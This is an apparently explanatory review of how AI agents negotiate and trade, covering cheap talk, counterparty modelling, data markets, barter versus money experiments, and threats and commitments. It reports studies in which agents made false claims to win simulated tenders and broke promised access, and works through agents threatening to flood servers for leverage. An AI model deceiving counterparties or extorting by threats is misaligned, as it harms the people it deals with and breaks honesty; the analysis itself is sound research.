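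Even with a single item, talk can matter if both sides have a say in the price. Farrell and Gibbons (1989), in *Cheap talk can matter in bargaining*, studied agents that can say how keen they are before they bargain. Sounding keen leads to a worse price but makes the talks more likely to continue. Suppose a buyer that sounds keen will certainly get the dataset for 58 credits, while one that sounds indifferent has an even chance of getting it for 48. A buyer that values the dataset at 70 gains 12 by sounding keen and 11 on average by sounding indifferent, so it tells the truth. A buyer that values it at 60 would gain 2 by sounding keen and 6 on average by sounding indifferent, so it doesn't pretend to be keen.

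None of this removes the limit set by the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem. However, Farrell and Rabin cite a 1995 experiment in which human bargainers who could talk obtained more than the theoretical maximum, and they conclude that some people tell the truth even when lying would benefit them.

### Knowing what the other side wants

To make the trade of regions for months, an agent has to work out what the other side values and then get something in return for each concession. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) found that language models were much better at the first than the second.

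In their main experiment, two copies of the model Qwen3-235B negotiated the sale of a car and had to agree on ten terms, including price, delivery date, colour and warranty. The researchers drew each side's preferences at random and scored deals for each side from 0, its worst possible contract, to 1, its ideal. In some conditions, one or both agents also received a ranked list of what the other side valued, with advice to demand something in return for every concession. The table gives the results for 100 negotiations per condition.

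| Who received the list | Buyer's average score | Seller's average score | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

Sellers did worst when only they had the list. The buyers' gain of 0.069 in that condition is unlikely to be due to chance. The sellers' loss of 0.044 is less certain, but there is no sign that the list helped them.

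The agents' written reasoning shows that they understood the other side fairly well. By the middle of the talks, informed buyers were right about more than 70% of the priorities they attributed to sellers. This figure partly measures whether the agents repeated a list they had been given, but agents without a list also did better than chance, so they must have inferred something from the conversation.

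Cosentino and colleagues then checked whether an agent that made a concession also gained on its own priorities in the same offer. On average, the gain was close to zero or negative. When only one side had the list, that side tended to get the least in return for its concessions. Sellers moved toward what they believed buyers wanted, while buyers held back what they believed sellers wanted. When the two sides preferred different options for the car's model, interior, warranty or service, the buyer got its choice in 63% to 91% of cases. Sellers that gave way on the model or the interior didn't get a noticeably higher price.

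In 123 sedan negotiations, the first price that either agent named predicted the final price well, while the weight that each side gave to price predicted it poorly. Cosentino and colleagues attribute this to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first number mentioned. But they didn't set the opening price at random, so the model's general estimate of what a sedan costs could have influenced both the first price and the last.

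The researchers also tried to force reciprocity by making both agents write down a term to concede, a term to demand and the exact exchange before each offer. When both agents had lists, this requirement raised the share of failed negotiations from 13% to 20% and did not make the deals more efficient. In one example, the buyer offered a 15% down payment in return for a $7,000 trade-in allowance. The seller replied that it would include accessories if the allowance went back to $5,000. Each proposal was sensible by itself, but the seller's undid the buyer's instead of building on it.

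Repeating the experiments with DeepSeek-R1 gave similar results for sellers. Giving the list only to the seller again raised the buyer's score by about 0.07, and the forced exchanges again did not clearly improve efficiency. But DeepSeek's buyers were also accommodating, so the hard bargaining by Qwen's buyers may be specific to Qwen.

The instructions probably contributed to the one-sided concessions. The researchers told agents that any deal above their reservation value was better than none, and set that value at the worst possible contract, so nearly any deal was acceptable. Both models date from 2025, and the weakness that Cosentino and colleagues found may not apply to newer ones. In the barter game of Erdogan and colleagues, where agents saw exact values instead of a ranked list, GPT-6 Sol did use what it knew to get a larger share.

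### False claims in simulated tenders

In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) had AI agents compete for contracts in 50 scenarios. Reuters, reporting on the study, wrote that agents running on Chinese models had lied about their abilities in order to win a simulated business tender (AsiaOne, *China's AI agents can lie and scheme*, 2026). The study also tested American models, which lied at a similar rate.

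In one scenario, a client needs a website within 14 days for at most $5,000. One bidder can do it for $3,500 but needs 21 days, while the other needs 10 days but charges at least $6,500. Each bidder knows its own limits, and the client sees only what the bidders write. The standard instructions told bidders to highlight their strengths and persuade the client, without mentioning honesty. GPT-4o played the client, and another copy compared each bidder's statements with that bidder's true profile.

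Each bidder then reviewed the result of a session and rewrote its own strategy once, with no guidance about lying. The table shows how often the bidders made false claims before and after this revision.

| Model | Sessions with a false claim | Turns with a false claim |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max-Preview | 88% → 94% | 52% → 68% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 84% → 92% | 40% → 60% |
| Kimi-K2 | 88% → 92% | 44% → 56% |
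| GPT-5 | 94% → 98% | 64% → 78% |
| Grok-4 | 86% → 90% | 36% → 48% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 90% → 96% | 54% → 70% |

*跟美國模型一起學壞？* (黃, 2026), a Chinese-language summary of the Reuters report, mixes up the two measures. It gives the three Chinese models' initial rates as 88%, 84% and 88%, which are shares of sessions, and then reports a rise of 12 to 20 percentage points, which is for turns. The share of sessions with a false claim rose by only 4 to 8 points.

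Some of the study's figures are also hard to reconcile. The "before" results come from tenders in which each bidder made a single proposal, so the share of deceptive sessions and the share of deceptive turns should be identical. The client had to choose one of the two bidders, so their win rates in these tenders should add up to 100%, but the reported rates add up to 14% at most. The exact rates are therefore doubtful. The finding that the agents often lied is more reliable, because two human experts checked 50 sessions and largely agreed with the automated auditor about which turns were deceptive.

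It is less clear that lying helped the agents win. Win rates rose sharply after the revision, from 6% to 48% for GPT-5, but the agents may also have improved their proposals in other ways. In the first tenders, explicit permission to lie had made false claims more common but had not consistently improved win rates. Ying and colleagues call deception an "evolutionarily stable strategy", but a single revision can't show that it would persist over many generations of competition.

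The researchers also told some agents to win without lying, because "being caught will ruin your reputation". In these runs, about 40% of turns still contained a false claim. Gemini and Kimi averaged more than five false claims per session, compared with fewer than four under neutral guidance. However, these agents' original instructions explicitly permitted deception, so they had conflicting orders.

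The scenarios gave the agents strong reasons to lie. In the website example, neither bidder could honestly meet the client's terms, the client had no way to check a claim, and the winner faced no penalty for failing to deliver. The results are therefore weak evidence of how often agents would lie in a market with contracts and repeat customers.

### Whether the listener notices

A lie is less useful if the listener recognises it. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test of how well Claude models recognise lies. A listening agent had to make 10 to 15 decisions, such as which of two routes to take, and could learn about the world only from four scripted "scouts" whose reports partly overlapped. One scout lied at a fixed rate about facts that mattered to the decision, and nobody warned the listener that a source might be unreliable.

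The researchers compared the listener with two simple policies. One was to trust every report, and the other was to exclude a scout once its reports contradicted those of two other scouts. In the routing task, Claude Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85% of the time as the liar lied more often, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell as low as 62%. Newer models generally did better.

The overlapping reports made lies easier to detect here than in most bargaining, because a lie would eventually contradict a true report. A buyer facing a single seller has no second report to compare. The scripted scout also lied at a constant rate, whereas a strategic seller could be honest about small matters and lie only about the most valuable one.

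Making agents more suspicious also makes it harder for them to pool information. In another of Anthropic's tests, groups of four agents had to choose between two options. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong one, and the decisive facts were spread among individual members. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for groups of other models. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. An agent that distrusts any claim it can't confirm would do badly here, because each decisive fact came from only one member.

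### Checks and reputation

Checking can make a statement credible if the penalty for lying is large enough. Suppose the dataset's price is halfway between the buyer's value of 70 and the seller's stated cost. A seller with a cost of 40 gets 55 credits if it is honest and 60 if it claims a cost of 50. The buyer audits one claim in ten, and a seller caught lying gets only 55 credits and loses a deposit. Lying then earns the seller an extra 5 credits nine times out of ten, so the deposit has to be more than 45 credits to deter it, which is three times the 15 credits it would gain from an honest sale. If the buyer audits half of all claims, a deposit of just over 5 credits is enough.

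An audit requires evidence, and there may be no evidence of what an item is worth to its owner. Claims about performance are easier to handle because they can be checked against the result. In the website tender, the client could agree to pay only if the site was ready in 14 days. The bidder that needs 21 days would then gain nothing by promising 14.

Reputation can deter lying without deposits if the agents expect to keep trading. Suppose a trusted seller earns 1 credit more on each later sale than a distrusted one, and the discount factor between sales is 0.9. Staying trusted is then worth 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + ..., or 9 credits. If the buyer is sure to discover a lie, the seller loses more than the 5 credits it gains by lying once. But if buyers discover only half of all lies, the expected loss is 4.5 credits, which is less than the gain.

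The calculation also assumes that a dishonest agent can't start again under a new name. If a new identity costs less than 5 credits, the seller can lie, switch identities and still profit. Anthropic points out that agents can be copied or repurposed at will, and that they currently enter a market "with no reputation to lose". A record attached to the principal would be harder to escape than one attached to an agent. Ying and colleagues' experiment included a warning about reputation but no such record, so it couldn't test whether a real one would deter lying.

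Repeated trade can help even with claims that nobody can check. Suppose a buyer expects about half of a seller's datasets to be expensive to share. Over 100 sales, the buyer could agree to pay the higher price for at most 50 datasets of the seller's choice. The seller then has a reason to save its claims for datasets that really are expensive, because a false claim about a cheap one uses up a claim it may need for an expensive one, which it would then have to sell at a loss or not at all. Tucker-Foltz and Zeckhauser likewise found that talk is useless in a single sale of one item but can become useful when the same buyer and seller repeat the sale.

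## Data, computing time and access as goods

Data differs from computing time, access to a system, and money because the buyer can make more copies, the seller still has the original, and neither side can reliably undo the exchange.

| Good | Does one agent's use exclude another's? | Can the buyer check quality first? | Can the parties undo the transfer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing time | Yes | Mostly, by running a short test job | Only for time not yet used |
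| Data | No, both can use a copy | Only by seeing at least some of the data | No, since the buyer may keep a hidden copy |
| Access rights | Usually not, until the system is full | Often, through a brief trial | The owner can end future access, but can't recover what the other agent copied |
| Money | Yes | Yes | Only if the recipient or the payment system returns it |

These differences matter when agents decide who delivers first. Suppose the buyer trades computing time worth 55 credits for the dataset. The buyer could receive the data and never provide the time, or the seller could use the time and never send the data, so whoever delivers first takes a risk. The agents can split the exchange into ten parts so that each risks only a tenth of the deal at a time, but this doesn't help if the data are useful only as a complete set. Access is safer to offer because the owner can cut it off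 as soon as the payments stop.

### Arrow's paradox

A buyer can't tell what a piece of information is worth until it has seen the information, and by then it no longer needs to pay. Arrow (1962) called this a "fundamental paradox" in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*. This differs from the problem of hidden values discussed earlier, because the buyer itself doesn't know how much the information is worth to it.

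Arrow suggested that a buyer might estimate the value of information from the average value of similar information in the past. Suppose half of all datasets are worth 70 credits to the buyer and half are worthless, and only the seller knows which kind it has. The buyer will pay at most 35. A seller with a good dataset loses 40 by sharing it, so it refuses to sell for 35, and only the worthless datasets remain on sale. A buyer that understands this pays nothing, and the sale of a good dataset, which would have created a surplus of 30 credits, never happens. In 1970, George Akerlof described the same kind of collapse in the market for used cars.

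A data seller can show the buyer a sample, but this gives part of the data away. It can also ask the buyer to sign a non-disclosure agreement. However, *NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) points out that to enforce it, the seller would have to detect a breach, gather evidence and go to court, which is expensive and uncertain.

### Inspecting the data and forgetting them

Unlike a person, a language model can come close to forgetting a document on request. Reading a text doesn't change the model's parameters, and an operator can delete the text from its current input. Rahaman, Weiss and colleagues (2024) built a simulated marketplace on this idea in *Language Models Can Reduce Asymmetry in Information Markets* (also known as *Redesigning Information Markets in the Era of Language Models*).

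In one marketplace, a principal gives its buying agent a question and a budget. The agent posts a request, and sellers' agents reply with prices and the full text of relevant passages. The buying agent reads the passages and decides which to buy. The marketplace then erases the passages it rejects from its memory, so the agent can use only the passages it bought in its answer.

The researchers filled the marketplace with passages from 725 papers about language models and wrote 110 questions with the help of a model. Each question came from a passage that answered it. In one test, agents chose among that passage and two alternatives, either after reading the contents or after seeing only the titles of the papers and sections. After reading the contents, Llama 2 bought the best passage and no other 18% more often, GPT-4 17% more often and GPT-3.5 5% more often. Inspection also led to better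 answers for the same spending, according to a GPT-4 judge. All three models are old, and newer ones would probably judge the passages better.

The main weakness is that sellers have to trust the marketplace, which controls the buying agents and does the deleting. Even if the deletion is perfect, the principal still sees the agent's decision, which can reveal something about the data. Suppose a principal tells its agent to buy a customer list only if a certain rival is on it. If the agent declines, the principal learns without paying that the rival isn't on the list.

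#### Proof of forgetting

Stephenson and colleagues propose replacing trust in an operator with a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer that outsiders, including the machine's owner, should be unable to read. The buyer and seller each send an agent into it. The seller's agent reveals everything, the agents bargain, and if both accept, the program releases the data and the payment together. If either refuses, the program deletes the whole session. The hardware can issue an attestation, a signed proof of which program it is running.

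In the model, the agents divide the gain by Nash's rule, so the original dataset would sell for 55 credits, the same price as when both sides knew the values.

This only works if breaking the hardware is unprofitable. Stephenson and colleagues suggest splitting the secret among several providers, so that a certain number would have to collude to read it. Suppose there is an even chance of catching each dishonest provider, and each would lose 10 credits if the breach came to light. According to their formula, one provider can safely hold a secret worth up to 10 credits. If three providers have to collude, the limit rises to 210 credits, because each would get only a third of the secret's value and there is only a one in eight chance that all three escape detection. The calculation assumes that the providers' chances of detection are independent, which might not be true if they all used chips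 with the same flaw.

#### Do agents trust the proof?

In theory, a seller's agent should disclose everything inside a secure environment. Bottazzi and Park (2026), in *Security awareness in LLM agents*, tested whether language models do. A buyer asked about an invention, and a judge model scored the seller's reply from 0 (no disclosure) to 1 (full disclosure). The researchers ran each combination of ten models, ten inventions and four prompt versions five times, for 2,000 runs in total.

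| Evidence in the seller's prompt | Average disclosure |
|---|---|
| The environment is not secure | 0.30 |
| A statement that it is secure | 0.45 |
| The same statement and a passed attestation | 0.47 |
| The same statement and a failed attestation | 0.09 |

All ten models disclosed less after a failed attestation than after the statement alone. A passed attestation had mixed effects, raising Claude Sonnet 4.6's score from 0.24 to 0.64 but lowering GPT-4o's by 0.53. The effect of the statement alone is more worrying, because a dishonest buyer could write it too.

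The researchers scored a single reply, so low scores may come from agents holding back at first and disclosing more later, rather than from distrust of the environment. But Bottazzi and Park had also tried secure negotiation in the board game Diplomacy, where players make secret pacts, and the agents formed fewer and weaker alliances than with ordinary negotiation. Secure hardware might therefore remove the reason for secrecy without making current agents more open.

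#### What the seller leaves out

A buyer who fully inspects the information still can't tell what the seller has left out. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2026), in *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets*, give an example in which a buyer thinks an event has a 10% chance of happening. The seller has one fact that would raise the estimate to 40% and a second that would then lower it to 20%. Under the standard logarithmic score, a forecaster expects to gain more from moving its estimate from 10% to 40% than from 10% to 20%. So if the buyer pays according to how useful the information looks after inspection, the seller earns more by leaving out the second fact.

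Their remedy is to let the buyer's agent inspect and buy further information about what it is considering, such as a fact-check from another seller, then information about the fact-check, and so on up to a fixed depth. The agent also has to keep what it buys. In their example, an agent learns that raw legumes are toxic and that boiling removes the toxins. If it uses the second fact only to decide which other facts to buy, and then forgets it, it will avoid legumes and eat something less healthy. They proved that, before seeing the offers, a rational buyer would prefer their procedure to any alternative that also bases each decision only on information bought for that decision. But the procedure can't supply a correction that nobody else has.

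### Selling to three buyers

Resale is a separate problem. Suppose a seller that doesn't compete with its customers has a dataset that three buyers each value at 70 credits. Making a copy costs nothing, everyone knows the values, and each pair that trades splits the gain evenly. If the buyers can't resell the data, the seller gets 35 credits from each, or 105 in total.

If they can resell, the first buyer becomes a competitor. Arrow had noted that any one purchaser can destroy the seller's monopoly, and Ali, Chen-Zion and Lillethun (2020), in *Reselling Information*, worked out how far the price falls. Suppose one buyer remains, two agents can sell to it, and waiting for the next meeting costs it 2% of its gain. A seller that waits has only an even chance of being the next to meet the buyer, so waiting costs it 51% of the price p. An even split of the gain from trading now rather than later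 requires

0.51p = 0.02(70 − p),

which gives a price of about 2.6 credits. As meetings become more frequent, the price approaches zero.

Each of the three buyers would therefore rather wait for another to buy first. If everyone expects the seller to trade with whichever buyer it meets, even the first price falls to nearly zero. The seller's best response is to choose one buyer and refuse to deal with the others until that buyer has paid. The chosen buyer then can't wait for a cheap copy, so it pays 35. The seller earns almost nothing after that, so its total falls from 105 to about 35.

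A seller with no copying costs might still refuse a high price for an unrestricted copy, because the buyer could resell it to the seller's other customers. Suppose the seller can charge each of three buyers 35 credits for a copy they can't resell, and one of them offers 60 for an unrestricted copy instead. Accepting would lose the seller the 70 credits it could earn from the other two, so its reservation value for the unrestricted copy is 70, and the offer is too low. With a fourth buyer, the reservation value would be 105, more than any one buyer would pay. A buyer that considered only copying costs would misunderstand why the seller refused.

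Resale also affects whether the data gets collected. If the dataset costs 60 credits to collect, a seller that expects 105 will collect it, while one that expects 35 won't, even though the three copies would be worth 210 credits to the buyers. However, Arrow argues that once information exists and costs nothing to send, the efficient policy is to give it to everyone for free.

#### Payment in advance

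Ali and colleagues found a way for the seller to earn the full 105 credits without banning resale. The seller first sells two tokens that have no use of their own. Only the buyer left without a token may buy the first copy, for 35 credits. After that, the token holders can get copies for almost nothing. A token saves its holder from paying 35 credits for the first copy, so it is worth about 35 credits. The seller collects 35 credits three times and has no reason to release the data early. But this is only one equilibrium, and it works only if every agent expects the others to follow it.

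A licence is the more familiar solution. *Agent TCP/IP* (Muttoni and Zhao, 2025) proposes a protocol in which agents negotiate machine-readable licences and record them on a blockchain run by the authors' organisation. The terms can cover resale, royalties, expiry and revocation. The sample code includes a 5% royalty on resale, which would bring in only about 0.13 credits on a copy resold for 2.6. It also includes a ban on resale, which would protect the seller much better if someone could enforce it, but the blockchain only shows who has a licence and can't track who has a copy.

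#### When the buyers compete

In these examples, a copy is worth 70 credits to each buyer no matter who else has one. When buyers compete with each other, a copy is worth less to each of them as more of them get one. *A Survey on Data Markets* (2024) calls this effect a negative externality.

Suppose a copy of a dataset is worth 70 credits to a sole owner, 40 to each of two owners, and 20 to each of three. If the seller and each buyer split that value evenly and buyers can't resell, the seller earns 35 credits from one sale, 40 from two, or 30 from three, so it would prefer to stop at two. But once two buyers have paid 20 credits each, the seller can earn another 10 by selling to the third. The first two buyers foresee this and pay only 10 each, which leaves the seller with 30 in total. A believable promise not to sell a third copy would therefore be worth 10 credits to the seller. According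 to *Equilibrium of Data Markets with Externality* (2023), real data markets usually don't guarantee that a buyer will be the only owner.

### Data about other people

A sale can also harm people who take no part in it. Suppose the dataset reveals facts about 500 customers, each of whom would pay 0.1 credits to keep those facts private. The buyer and seller still gain 30 credits between them, but the customers lose 50, a net loss of 20 credits. Requiring the seller's consent doesn't prevent this. Deleting the data after a failed negotiation doesn't either, because most of the harm comes from successful sales.

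Asking each customer for consent would help only partly, because data about some people can reveal facts about others. *The Economics of Social Data* (2020) analyses a firm that uses consumers' data to learn what they want. If everyone has nearly the same tastes, the firm can learn almost as much from 499 records as from 500. A customer who withholds their record therefore gains little privacy, and the firm has little reason to pay any one customer for theirs.

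People can also benefit when others share their data. Suppose many people own the same model of bathroom scale, which has the same unknown error in every home. Other people's readings can help you correct your own, but a company can't learn your weight from them. So whether sharing helps or harms other people depends on whether the records have personal facts in common or only measurement error. An agent that sells records would have to work out the effect on people who aren't its principal and have no agent in the negotiation.

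### Barter and matching wants

Agents without money can swap goods directly, but each has to find a partner that has the good it wants and will accept what it offers in return. Economists call this a double coincidence of wants. If twelve agents each own one good and each wants one of the other eleven goods at random, an agent has a one in eleven chance that the owner of the good it wants also wants the good it owns.

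A chain of swaps can help agents trade when no two of them each have what the other wants. Suppose agent A has data and wants computing time, B has computing time and wants access to a system, and C has access and wants data. A can swap its data for C's access rights, if C can transfer them, and then swap those for B's computing time. But A has to accept something it doesn't want and rely on B to take it later.

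Money makes exchange routine because every seller accepts it. In *Money as Minimal Complexity*, Dubey, Sahi and Shubik (2015) compared ways of organising trade by how long it takes to exchange one good for another and how much information is needed to find the exchange rate. With more than three goods, all but three arrangements are outperformed by another on these measures. The three are a market for every pair of goods, a circle in which each good trades for the next, and a hub in which one good serves as money. Ten goods would need 45 markets if every pair had its own, but only nine with a hub. In a companion paper, *Graphical Exchange Mechanisms* (2015), they proved that only the hub keeps both measures within a fixed limit as the number of goods grows.

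Data, computing time and access would work poorly as money. An agent could spend a copy of its data and keep the original, unused computing time expires, and an owner can cancel access. Agents therefore need a separate unit of account or reliable credit.

### Experiments with barter, credit and money

AI agents can send far more messages than people can, so they might be able to find chains of swaps without money. Imas and Krishnan tested this idea. Each agent started with one good and wanted another, and could take one action per round. An agent succeeded if it got the good it wanted. The researchers compared four arrangements:

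- Barter: the agents negotiated swaps in pairs. This worked in small groups, but the success rate fell below 50% by the time there were 8 to 12 agents.
- Central planning: a hub with full information about the agents helped to coordinate them. This did only slightly better.
- Credit: agents could give each other IOUs, which are promises to pay later. Some trades went through, but the system didn't scale.
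- Money: agents placed bids and offers on an exchange. Every agent succeeded, and the work grew only in proportion to the number of agents.

An IOU becomes money when agents accept it because they expect to pass it on, even if they want nothing from the agent that issued it. This never happened in the experiment, although the models could explain in conversation why it would make sense. Krishnan wrote in a reply to a reader on his blog, Strange Loop Canon, that the agents "never made the leap" unless someone explicitly told them to use money.

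It is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from money itself, because the last arrangement also added an exchange, and the exchange's prices stayed fixed in one run with eight agents. Central planning probably failed because of how these agents planned and followed instructions, rather than because of a limit on planning in general. If the exchange could give every agent what it wanted, a solution existed, and an ordinary program with a list of goods and wants could have found it immediately. Agents can also barter well, as they did in Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), where they traded books on behalf of the company's employees.

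In *Money as a Medium of Exchange in an Economy with Artificially Intelligent Agents*, Marimon, McGrattan and Sargent (1990) simulated much simpler agents, which adjusted their trading rules according to the results and came to use one of the goods as money. Learning from repeated trades may matter more here than knowing the theory. A reader of Krishnan's blog similarly suggested that agents might need to remember failed swaps before they would look for something better.

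#### Trading energy and access

Zhang and Shang (2026), in *AI Agent Economics*, gave agents a common unit from the start but no instructions about how to trade. Each simulated world had six agents, all running on either GPT or DeepSeek models, and lasted up to 25 days. Agents started with 38 units of "energy" and used 3 a day plus 0.08 for each call to the model. An agent that ran out was eliminated. Agents could earn more by solving cybersecurity tasks, but only three were available each day. They could also send messages, transfer energy and elect an agent to office.

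In twelve of the worlds, the agents made 86 transfers, worth 135 units in total. Thirty-four of the transfers went to agents that couldn't otherwise have met the next daily charge, and 30 of the recipients survived it. Some transfers were loans. These transfers are close to the unprompted exchange described at the start, since the researchers let the agents transfer energy but didn't ask them to.

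Zhang and Shang also ran a world without paid work, in which the agents talked and held elections but transferred nothing. They conclude that, without productive work, the ability to transfer energy wasn't enough to start trade. The evidence is weak because it comes from one world, and two of the twelve worlds with paid work had no transfers either.

A stronger comparison comes from four worlds in which energy existed but running out of it had no consequences. The agents made only one transfer, compared with 41 in the matching worlds where energy mattered. They still competed for access to the tasks, which the elected agent assigned. Candidates made 36 promises of access and kept 9, and five times an agent traded its vote for access. Only one promise counted as clearly broken, probably because many candidates lost and had no access to give.

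## Threats, commitments and hostile exchanges

In most of the examples so far, an agent that refused a deal kept what it already had. But the other side can also threaten to leave it worse off if it refuses. For example, the buyer's agent might write, "Sell me the dataset for 45 credits, or I will flood your server with requests."

A buyer's proposal is a threat if refusing it would leave the seller worse off than if the two had never met. A plain bid of 45 credits is an offer, because a seller that refuses it keeps everything it had.

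Philosophers call the situation used for this comparison the baseline. Kiener's encyclopedia article *Coercion* explains that Robert Nozick considered two baselines in 1969, the normal course of events and the morally required one. In Nozick's example, a slave owner who beats a slave every morning proposes to skip tomorrow's beating if the slave does something for him. The proposal is an offer compared with a normal morning, but a threat compared with what morality requires. It is also a threat compared with never having met the owner, and this baseline avoids having to decide what morality requires. *Coercion* (2026), a handout for an ethics course, attributes a similar test to Harry Frankfurt, who asked what would have happened if the proposer had never intervened.

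The definition doesn't determine who is in the right. A police officer who says "drop the gun or I will shoot" is making a threat, while someone who charges a ruinous price for a life-saving drug is making an offer. Frankfurt disliked the second result and argued that withholding a benefit becomes a threat when the recipient badly needs it, can't readily get it elsewhere, and faces an unfair price. This reintroduces a moral judgement about which prices are unfair.

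### Three hard cases

Suppose the seller's agent has sent the buyer free daily updates for a year and will now stop unless the buyer pays 10 credits a month. Refusing would make the buyer worse off than it was last month, but not worse off than if it had never met the seller, so this is an offer. Frankfurt likewise thought that a merchant who raises his prices is only making a worse offer. The demand can become a threat if the buyer has come to rely on the updates. Suppose the buyer shut down its own data collection, and restarting it would cost 25 credits. If the free year was worth 30 credits, the buyer is still 5 credits better off than if it had never met the seller. If the year was worth only 10, the buyer is 15 credits worse off, and the demand is a threat even if the seller never planned it that way.

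A warning describes a harm that doesn't depend on the speaker. The philosophy paper *Is that a threat?* gives the example "Mother will be furious if you don't do this for me". Mother would be just as furious if the speaker had said nothing. An agent that writes "your server will fail if these requests continue" is warning the recipient if other agents are sending the requests, but probably threatening it if the agent is sending them itself.

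In the third case, an agent floods a shared job queue and asks another agent for 10 credits to stop. If the blockage costs the victim 20 credits, paying is better for it than leaving the queue blocked. But the victim would have had a clear queue if the two had never met, so this is a threat that the first agent has already begun to carry out.

An agent with a lot of work of its own is harder to judge. In one of Anthropic's experiments, agents sharing a system with limited bandwidth had no other way to coordinate, so they flooded it with requests, up to 30 per second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million job requests and accepted 117. These agents were trying to get their own jobs through, not to be paid for stopping. If one had accepted payment to slow down, it would have been selling its place in the queue, like the assistant that gave up a holiday booking for a fee. So "never met"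 has to mean that the first agent didn't know anyone might pay it, not that the possible payer didn't exist.

Without this refinement, ordinary nuisances would count as threats. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion* mention an account with this problem. If Jones disapproves of Smith's television watching and Smith offers to change it for a fee, the account treats the proposal as coercive.

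It can still be hard to find out what an agent would have done otherwise. Stuart Armstrong's essay *Extortion and trade negotiations* describes photographers who sell couples pictures of their affairs. Perhaps none of them set out to blackmail anyone, but only those who happen to work near popular meeting places earn enough to stay in business. Companies that keep whichever agents earn the most could similarly end up with agents that clog queues, without anyone intending it.

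### Why extortion looks like trade

Once someone has made a threat, the payoffs look like those of a trade. In an example from *Factors of extortion scenarios*, Alice and Bob each have $10,000. Alice can press a button that destroys all of Bob's money and costs her $500, and she demands $1,000 not to press it. If Bob pays, he has $9,000 and she has $11,000, so both are better off than if she presses the button.

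The default, meaning what would have happened without the threat, distinguishes this from trade. In Armstrong's definition of extortion, giving in leaves the victim worse off than the default, and carrying out the threat leaves both sides worse off than the default. Without the threat, Bob would have kept his $10,000 and Alice would have kept the $500, so this is extortion.

*Unpacking the Concept of “Blackmail”* discusses why the default should matter once it is no longer possible. One answer is that the default affects which reputation Bob should want. He benefits if people know that he accepts good offers, because he will get more of them, but if they know that he pays extortionists, he will get more threats.

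### Threats that set the disagreement point

In Nash's 1950 model, the disagreement point, which is what each side gets if talks fail, is fixed in advance. In *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953), Nash let the bargainers choose it. Each side first announces what it will do if they don't agree, and these threats set the disagreement point for the bargaining that follows. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) notes that Nash proved that this game has exactly one equilibrium disagreement point.

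Suppose the buyer can flood the seller's server at a cost of 4 credits to itself and 20 to the seller. Nash's product for the dataset is then (p − 40 + 20)(70 − p + 4), or (p − 20)(74 − p), which is largest at a price of 47. The threat lowers the price by 8 credits, half the difference between the harm to the seller and the cost to the buyer. The table gives prices for some other threats.

| What happens if the talks fail | Seller's result | Buyer's result | Agreed price |
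|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 55 |
| Buyer floods the server | −20 | −4 | 47 |
| Buyer makes a larger, more expensive attack | −30 | −20 | 50 |
| Buyer floods the server, seller cuts off other services to the buyer | −22 | −16 | 52 |

The larger attack does more damage but gets the buyer a worse price, because it also costs the buyer more. In the last row, the seller makes a counter-threat and recovers 5 of the 8 credits it had lost.

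At a price of 47, the seller still gains 7 credits compared with never having met the buyer. Under Armstrong's definition, this is extortion only if the default is the deal at 55 they would otherwise have made, not if it is no contact. If flooding would instead cost the seller 60 credits and the buyer 4, the price falls to 27 and the seller loses 13 credits on the sale, which makes the threat extortion under either default.

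No one carries out a threat in this model, because the two sides always agree. But the model assumes that they would have to carry out their threats if they failed to agree. If the buyer could choose, it would have no reason to spend 4 credits flooding the server after the talks failed, and a seller that knew this could ignore the threat. Abreu and Pearce (2015), in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, found that enforcement is much less of a problem when the two sides interact repeatedly. An agent may then have reason to carry out a threat today because this affects later bargains.

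### Gaining power by giving up choices

In a single negotiation, an agent needs some other way to make its threats and demands believable. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) argued that a bargainer can gain power by giving up the freedom to concede. Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, who makes an enforceable bet with a third party under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. He can now truthfully tell the seller that $16,000 is his limit.

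The dataset's buyer could do the same by agreeing to forfeit 30 credits if it pays more than 42. At 43, it would lose 3 credits overall, so the seller has to choose between selling at 42 and not selling at all. Schelling noted that the seller can undo such a bet by paying the third party a small sum to release the buyer. A good commitment therefore needs a third party that the seller can't reach or persuade.

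A principal can also commit by sending an agent whose instructions nobody can change before the deadline. This is easy to do with software, but it only works if the other side knows about it. Agents that communicate through A2A can't see each other's instructions, and AP2 doesn't show the merchant the buyer's budget. A seller that doesn't know about a buyer's limit of 42 may hold out for 55 and lose the sale.

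Threats raise the same problem. According to Schelling, someone who says they will fight if attacked may only be describing what they would want to do anyway. But a threat needs a commitment when carrying it out would hurt the threatener and gain nothing. One solution is to divide the threat into small steps. The buyer might not be believed if it threatened a ruinous attack, but it could slow the server slightly after each refusal to show that it was willing to continue.

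### When both sides commit

If only one side can commit, it gets most of the surplus. Schelling imagined a culture in which the words "cross my heart" make an offer absolutely binding. When people bargain face to face, whoever says the words first wins. But when they bargain by letter, each may sign a binding demand before the other's letter arrives, and if the demands are incompatible, there is no sale.

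Suppose the dataset's buyer can commit to paying at most 45 credits and the seller can commit to accepting at least 65. Each chooses without seeing the other's choice. The table gives the buyer's gain first, assuming they settle at 55 if neither commits.

| | Seller waits | Seller commits to 65 |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer waits | 15, 15 | 5, 25 |
| Buyer commits to 45 | 25, 5 | 0, 0 |

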